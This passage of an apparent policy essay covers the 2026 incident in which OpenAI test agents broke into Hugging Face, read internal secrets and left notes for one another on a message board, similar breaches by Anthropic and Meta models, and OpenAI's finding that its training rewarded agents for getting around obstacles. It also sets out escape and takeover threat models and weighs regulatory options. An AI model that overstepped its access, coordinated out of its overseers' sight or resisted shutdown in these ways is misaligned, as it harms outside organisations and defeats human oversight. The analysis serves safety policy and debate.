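| July 5 | After a server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator rights on it | Rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |
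| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Staff linked their agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | | Told the public |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. They treated the incident as a fault in one server, repaired it and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet by the next day.

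OpenAI had the legal right to stop its own tests, but it does not seem to have settled who in the company should use that right, and when. On June 27 the question went to on-call staff. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and notifying the people affected. Since OpenAI made this plan after the accident, these matters were probably unclear before it. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, gives a similar explanation in its headline.

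Once OpenAI's staff understood that something was wrong, they acted quickly. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of July 19, and the public learned of the company's role two days later. The agents had escaped supervision, but people could still stop them, so the failure of technical control was temporary. It came closer to a permanent loss than this suggests, because on the day of the alert the agents also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

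Given these dates, a legal deadline for reporting incidents would have helped little, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A duty to halt a test after certain warning signs might have prevented the attack, but only if somebody had listed the right signs in advance, and few people would have thought to include agents leaving notes for one another on a file server.

OpenAI already had software that could have caught the agents. The automatic review system from its commercial products flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. In another test, giving the models the standard ChatGPT setup made them far less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. The company had left these protections off to measure what its models could do at full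 strength, which is a defensible reason. The outcome still fits the economic argument about outsiders, since the protections covered OpenAI's customers but not Hugging Face.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended, and that this became more common as training continued. It learned this only by reviewing old records with better monitoring tools.

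Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, saying that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed this on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's openness may have prompted the others to check their records, which would count in favour of voluntary disclosure but would also mean that they had not checked thoroughly before.

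### Pauses and published investigations

Self-regulation also led to restraint that cost money. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the breach, and of models derived from it. It also delayed other training runs and the release of Astra, its next flagship model. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned run until August 28. No American authority could license those training runs, and OpenAI took the first of these steps about a month before Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the breach.

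OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products while in a close race, which is evidence against the claim that competition always defeats caution. However, it did so after an embarrassing public failure, when customers and officials were watching, so this is little evidence of how a company would respond to a private warning. OpenAI also decided for itself what had to improve before it resumed.

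The outside investigation is probably the best case for voluntary transparency. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to conduct it and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

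OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period the researchers could examine, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did not cover the company's planned fixes. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised on those, but it was working for OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

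METR depends on good relations with developers. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, with enough access to training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred before.

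### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) proposed three steps towards slowing the whole industry: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea of a slowdown, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

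A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported that month. Such evaluators could improve on METR's visit by being in the building when the early warnings came. They would be much less useful if they could only advise. On June 27 OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board, but no one had decided to stop.

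The second step raises a problem under competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and a deal between competitors to produce less, or to produce it later, is a textbook example. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the Act does not let competitors excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety would be making a similar argument, and anyone who suffered a loss from the delay might sue them for three times that loss.

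Antitrust law lets any company pause by itself, and it lets competitors jointly ask Congress for rules that bind them all. Courts usually judge shared technical standards by their overall effect on competition, so common safety tests are probably lawful if the companies do not use them to keep rivals out. An agreement about when to train or release models carries the serious legal risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. Informal approval from officials does not make an agreement lawful either, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 case about oil companies.

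Congress could remove the obstacle by granting an exemption or by imposing the slowdown itself. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need legislation to do it safely, even if they would all keep their promises. Such a law was unlikely to pass under Trump. Sputnik reported that he dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and argued that the United States could not let China take the lead.

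### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is one page long. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four things:

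- controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the text says it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. None of the four promises would slow development. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

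No authority can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the closer government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.

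Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. The accord improves on the 2023 promises in the first two respects. It calls for specific bodies that a company either has or lacks, and it is aimed at companies that train or deploy frontier models. It does little for verification, because the auditors report to the company's board and none of the four promises includes publishing their findings.

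The July breach helps show how much the accord would add. OpenAI already had security monitoring, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees safety, but the early warnings did not reach the people who needed them. An outside auditor might have discovered this by following a real alert through the company to see who received it and whether that person could halt a test. The accord allows that kind of audit, but it also allows one that only confirms that the right committees exist, which would have missed the problem.

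By early December the companies had agreed mostly on dates. In addition to the deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees, they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. They are to form their internal teams by December 31. They also promised to keep models out of systems the models are not authorized to enter, which is the commitment most relevant to the summer's breaches. For the technical controls that would do this, they agreed only to announce a roadmap and timeline by the end of the year.

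## How lasting inaction could cost people control

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff could still stop their agents once they understood what was happening. The larger worry about leaving AI to voluntary rules is that people will one day lose control, which could happen in three ways. People may lose technical control of AI systems. They may lose influence over their economy, culture and governments as these come to rely on AI, even if every system obeys its operator. And governments may decide to restrain AI development only after they have lost the ability to do so.

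Each loss would come at the end of a chain of events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each event needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not carry over to the next. If a chain has five events, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. The total risk could be higher, because other chains may lead to the same outcome.

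### Losing technical control

The usual argument begins with recursive self-improvement. It needs all of these things to happen:

1. AI systems take over most of the research that produces more capable AI systems.
2. Their abilities then grow faster than people's ability to check and restrain them.
3. Some systems act against their operators' intent in ways that tests fail to reveal.
4. Those systems have enough access to computers, money or infrastructure to do serious harm before anyone stops them.
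5. People cannot regain control afterwards.

Automation of AI research has clearly begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure is self-reported and counts code rather than discoveries, so research may have sped up by much less. The paper also warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

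In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, so research would accelerate sharply once the two totals were similar. They expect less acceleration where research needs slow or expensive experiments. Training a frontier model is such an experiment, and automated researchers would have to wait for chips as human researchers do.

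Sienicki and Sienicki describe the second link as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check and stop. They admit that nobody has a scale for measuring either, and that safeguards may remain adequate even while the gap grows. In 2026, eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning sign and its discovery of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that oversight was already falling behind. But the company had software that could have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so better use of existing tools might have closed much of the gap. AI checkers can also improve along with the systems they check, although they may share those systems' flaws.

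OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, which supports the third link. A developer can evidently produce unwanted behaviour and not notice for some time. This is still far from a lasting aim to escape human control, since the agents were mostly acting to get passing scores on a test. A system might seek resources or resist shutdown because that would help with almost any task, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable system must do so.

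The last two links rest mostly on conjecture. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers future models that could copy themselves to new servers, acquire computing power and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and thinks that even these might fail. But every model needs chips and electricity, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which people can switch off. That protection weakens as more chips end up elsewhere, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

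### Losing influence while the machines obey

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that even perfectly obedient AI would not prevent. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies, cultures and states also need people to do the work, which gives their leaders a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need for people disappears, and their deliberate influence weakens with it.

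American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster. Workers may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes their replacement more likely.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that traces public education and wider political rights partly to this dependence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas going without human believers.

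The argument also depends on these changes reinforcing one another. Citizens might vote to protect human jobs, but companies enriched by AI could use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

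The claim that states and markets depend on human work is well supported, and there is little sign yet that this dependence is ending. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI was changing the labour market only slowly, citing average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This account of his argument comes from *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute reply by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. However, Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. Their theory is therefore compatible with healthy wages as well as falling ones, which makes it hard to test in time.

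Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition, he says, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and change course. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

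This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less fair as a description of the paper, which discusses whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that AI could weaken their means of doing so. Jedlička does not show that the opposition would win, and the social conflict he predicts could also be dangerous.

Rules on the safety of frontier models would do little to prevent this loss. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Their concern has more to do with who receives the income from AI and which decisions the law reserves for people.

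### Losing the ability to restrain AI later

Barnett asks whether governments could restrict AI later, and leaves open whether they should do so now. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities, so he has demanding restrictions in mind. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermined the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

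He fears the arrival of a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which he defines broadly. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. His main ways of losing control over their development differ in how easily governments could reverse them:

| Development | Why it makes restraint harder | Can governments reverse it? |
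|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown owners | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Small, unmonitored groups of chips become sufficient | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| The model's weights become public | Anyone with a few chips may be able to run it | Almost impossible |
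| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions cost more and lose public support | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against restrictions | Yes |

Better training methods alone could defeat the scheme, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3 to 60 times per year. If nothing else changes, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after about ten and a half years at the lower rate, or less than three years at the higher rate. These estimates differ too much to tell how long the scheme would work.

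A dangerous model would be hard to contain even if its developer never released it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training normally leaves copies on many machines. A government could order the developer to delete them all, but it could not prove to a rival state that the developer had complied. Officials would then have to monitor the chips used to run models as well as those used to train them, and to track far smaller groups of chips.

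These points of no return may pass unnoticed. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. There is also no reliable test of whether a model could start a dangerous cycle of self-improvement on its own. Barnett concludes that governments should act before the signs are clear, and proposes five measures that he considers fairly cheap:

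- find and track existing AI chips, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work;
- keep chip production in a few places, through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- develop devices that can tell training from ordinary use;
- make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip holdings, and protect whistleblowers;
- start exchanging information with rival states, above all between the United States and China.

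Inaction would cause people to lose control in this way only if governments one day have good reason to restrain AI, at least one of these obstacles has become insurmountable by then, and earlier measures could have prevented that. The last condition is the most doubtful. Tracking chips does not stop researchers from publishing better training methods, and one uncooperative state could train a dangerous model. Barnett argues that states can cooperate despite deep distrust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites.

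Some of his measures also have bigger drawbacks than others. Research into monitoring devices commits a government to very little. But he also suggests limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and steering them towards cloud services, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large companies.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures of this kind would do more harm than good. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products, and the slow adoption of both by people and organisations. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they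 had to redesign whole factories around it.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even popular tools can be used for only a small share of work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

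Slow adoption gives people time to build controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Such control is a matter of degree. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works even if nobody understands every trading program.

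If they are right, none of the three chains of events will end with people losing control. AI systems will not get broad access to important infrastructure before people have learned to limit them. People will keep their economic role by moving to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and governments will not need the power to halt development.

AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denies that advanced AI would spread slowly and argues that people could not rely on controls without also making the systems' own goals safe. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but points out that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is logically correct, since one would expect a slow start on either view.

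Evidence from 2026 supports one half of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory more than the other. They report that Thompson accepts their view of jobs but not of safety, because AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. They reply that the two halves rest on different arguments, since a hospital takes years to adopt a new tool but an attacker can use one at once. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and they concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

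Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means using AI to find weaknesses in public systems before criminals do, and paying outside experts to report them. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They prefer this to restricting access because they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a restriction would delay misuse by only that long.

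Barnett also believes that barriers to the spread of AI are eroding, but he concludes that governments should strengthen them quickly. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about whether society could recover from the worst outcome. Resilience helps when, for example, a hospital loses its records and can restore them from a copy. It offers much less protection against a permanent loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unlikely to justify drastic intervention.

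The summer's breaches count against their 2025 premise that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during tests, before slow adoption could offer any protection. Their reply to Thompson, which mentions the June executive order only as a rumour, came before the breaches and so does not address them. They could fairly answer that the damage was limited and that the victims recovered.

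They also support some binding rules, including transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they regard testing before release as a fairly modest step. They are most suspicious of measures that rest on predicted harm, burden companies for other people's misuse, and bypass the normal legislative process. They admit that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. If a country rejects restrictions and then fails to invest in resilience, it will have neither to protect it.

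### Acting early or waiting

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. *Radical Optionality* applies this dilemma to AI. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, but if they wait too long, they may no longer be able to govern the technology.

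Waiting to act is riskier when technology advances quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's inventions arriving ten times as fast while people think at their usual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that learning by trial and error would take too long, so some institutions have to exist in advance, though they do not claim that faster progress must turn out worse.

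*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) calculates when it is worthwhile to delay adopting a new technology that might lead to a disaster. In its model, sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

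In a simple version of the model, a sector should switch when

*N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]*

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. It depends on the damage *δ*, as a multiple of the new technology's output, on the growth rates *g_N* and *g_O*, and on the rate *ρ* at which society discounts the future. The other symbols determine how likely that loss is. *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

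Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year and leaves half the affected sectors stuck with the new technology. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 20% more than the old one, and the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to 5.3%. A sector where the potential damage is twice its output then faces an expected loss equal to 18% of the old output, so it should switch. But if the potential damage is three times its output, the expected loss is 29%, and the sector should wait.

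If damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output, their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
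| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly. Its potential damage grows with its abilities, and most of its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay reduces them only slightly. In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make clear that this result holds only if the potential damages are large.

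Private firms would adopt the technology faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm counts only the square root of the social damage, so a loss of four times output counts as two. With growth of 2.6%, 92% of sectors would have adopted the technology by year 30, although the best share for society is 29%. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this, but regulators would need to know the damage in each sector. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

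The numbers are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. More importantly, they assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using AI, as the history of electricity suggests, they will learn little from a long wait, and it would be better to start with sectors where mistakes do little harm. The model also deals only with the adoption of AI, not its training, so it doesn't cover the risk from a dangerous system inside a developer's own data centre.

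Another economist, Joshua Gans, finds that liability after the event works better than restrictions beforehand in many situations, because courts know more by then. This favours waiting when a company can pay for the harm and society can repair it, but not when the harm is a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can also hold back a new sector in any year it chooses. Barnett argues that governments may lose that power, which strengthens the case for early measures that preserve it and impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor fear instead that each new technology will permanently give the state more power over what people may build and publish. The history they cite offers some reassurance. The American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings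 and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions.

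## The argument against new rules

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic intervention but accept some binding rules. Others think that even modest rules written specially for AI would usually be a mistake. Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, sets out this view in full in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes a cycle, repeated since the printing press, in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it and then legislate against it. He thinks the law should seldom change in response, and then only modestly and in general terms.

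Economists and industry groups add some points of their own, and together the case runs like this:

1. Regulators know less about AI than developers do, and they learn more slowly.
2. Rules written early direct safety work at the wrong things and are hard to change.
3. The fixed costs of complying favour large firms.
4. Large firms shape the rules to suit themselves.
5. Rules delay the benefits of AI, which costs lives and income.
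6. The law on fraud, negligence, product safety and competition already applies to AI.
7. So new rules would do more harm than good.

The conclusion does not depend on every one of these premises. If existing law already dealt with the danger, for instance, new rules would add little, and even a small drawback would count against them.

### What regulators can know

The first premise goes back to Hayek's (1945) attack on central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek asked how an economy can use facts that no single person knows in full. Some knowledge consists of general scientific laws, but much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may know which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central board cannot collect such facts in time, and its statistics combine things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that the "man on the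 spot" should decide, and that he could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the world from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

Dickinson applies this to AI. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, lawmakers would have to understand the sensors and software. They would also have to know how much risk each person would accept for more convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Nobody has all this information, and people often discover their own preferences only when they have to choose.

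The argument is weaker for frontier safety, because Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. Whether a model can break into a server and whether a test environment can contain it are mostly technical questions of this kind. American officials know less about them than developers do, but this is partly because the government's testing centre has a small budget, which Congress could raise.

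Prices also reveal little about harm to outsiders. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff, the people on the spot, advised that the test whose agents were using the message board could continue. They could not have learned from OpenAI's costs or revenues what the test might do to Hugging Face. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let engineers choose their own methods, but it gives little support for letting them decide alone how much risk other people should bear.

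### Rules that age

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider comments before the rule becomes final. Dickinson argues that this process has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating old rules, a problem lawyers call ossification. They rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to check.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly an AI rule could become outdated. As introduced in July 2026, the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power after about two years at the lowest rate of improvement in training methods that Barnett considers, and in less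 than seven months at the highest. The threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

An outdated rule can also make safety worse. If the law requires a test that no longer reveals anything, a developer's safety staff must still run it, which leaves them less time to look for new dangers.

Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency move the threshold, giving the rule an expiry date, or making each developer publish its own safety plan. California took the last approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. A company can revise its plan far faster than a legislature can revise a statute, but it may write a weak plan.

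A decision not to regulate can also become outdated. One federal proposal would stop states from making certain AI rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### What compliance costs

Even a useful rule can reduce competition, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms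 of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many small banks to leave the market.

The best-designed evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from France, where labour law puts much heavier duties on a firm once it has 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen argued that a firm just below the threshold has less reason to innovate, because a successful invention might push it over. They compared firms' sizes with their patents and found a dip in innovation just below 50 employees. Firms near the threshold also increased their innovation less than others when demand grew in their export markets. In the economists' model, the duties act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by a little over 5%. The loss was mainly in minor improvements, with little effect on more radical inventions.

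This is good evidence that a sharp threshold can discourage innovation. But the study concerns labour rules and was not designed to measure their benefits to employees. A safety rule that reduced patents by 5% could still be worth having if it prevented a serious accident.

Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, found larger effects:

- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. An early version of their paper put the relative fall in the number of European deals at about 18%.
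- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half.
- Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors a week after the law took effect. The market also became 17% more concentrated, because sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

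The privacy law applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data, including people who made apps in their spare time. A rule for a dozen frontier developers would directly affect far fewer small firms. Some of the lost apps may also have misused data, in which case losing them was partly a benefit.

Most of the figures on the cost of AI rules come from forecasts or surveys by groups that oppose them. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that a Californian rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. He adds that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. The second figure measures worry rather than cost. The first is of little use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier developers, because the Californian rule applies to companies that use AI in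 fields such as lending and hiring.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that SB 53's duty to publish safety protocols does not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This creates a threshold, as in France, but it should distort decisions much less, because few start-ups would turn away customers to avoid publishing safety protocols.

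### Stigler's theory of capture

Exemptions do not help if the largest firms write the rules. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea, now known as "regulatory capture", is closely associated with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase.

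In Stigler's theory, an industry can seek four favours from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such favours because each loses too little to study the matter, while a small group of producers has a lot to gain and can organise easily. ProMarket (2021) traces this last argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

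Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold back competition from trucks. He expected limits to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long and trucks competed less with railroads, and where roads were good. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits a contest between interest groups but is not conclusive, because a state acting only in the public interest would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

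In this case, the railroads used another industry's regulations against a rival. Ball sees a similar danger for a central AI regulator. Lawyers, teachers, health care companies and others whose income AI threatens could press it for safety rules that would mainly protect their jobs.

Stigler observed that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in the market, so his theory does not imply that the biggest firms always win. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received quotas equal to 3.8% of theirs.

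Regulatory capture can also end. Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter put in charge of the airline regulator in the late 1970s, decided the agency was beyond repair and helped abolish it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses this story to warn against government control of AI. The story supports the warning because the remedy came about forty years after the agency was created.

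### The charge against Anthropic

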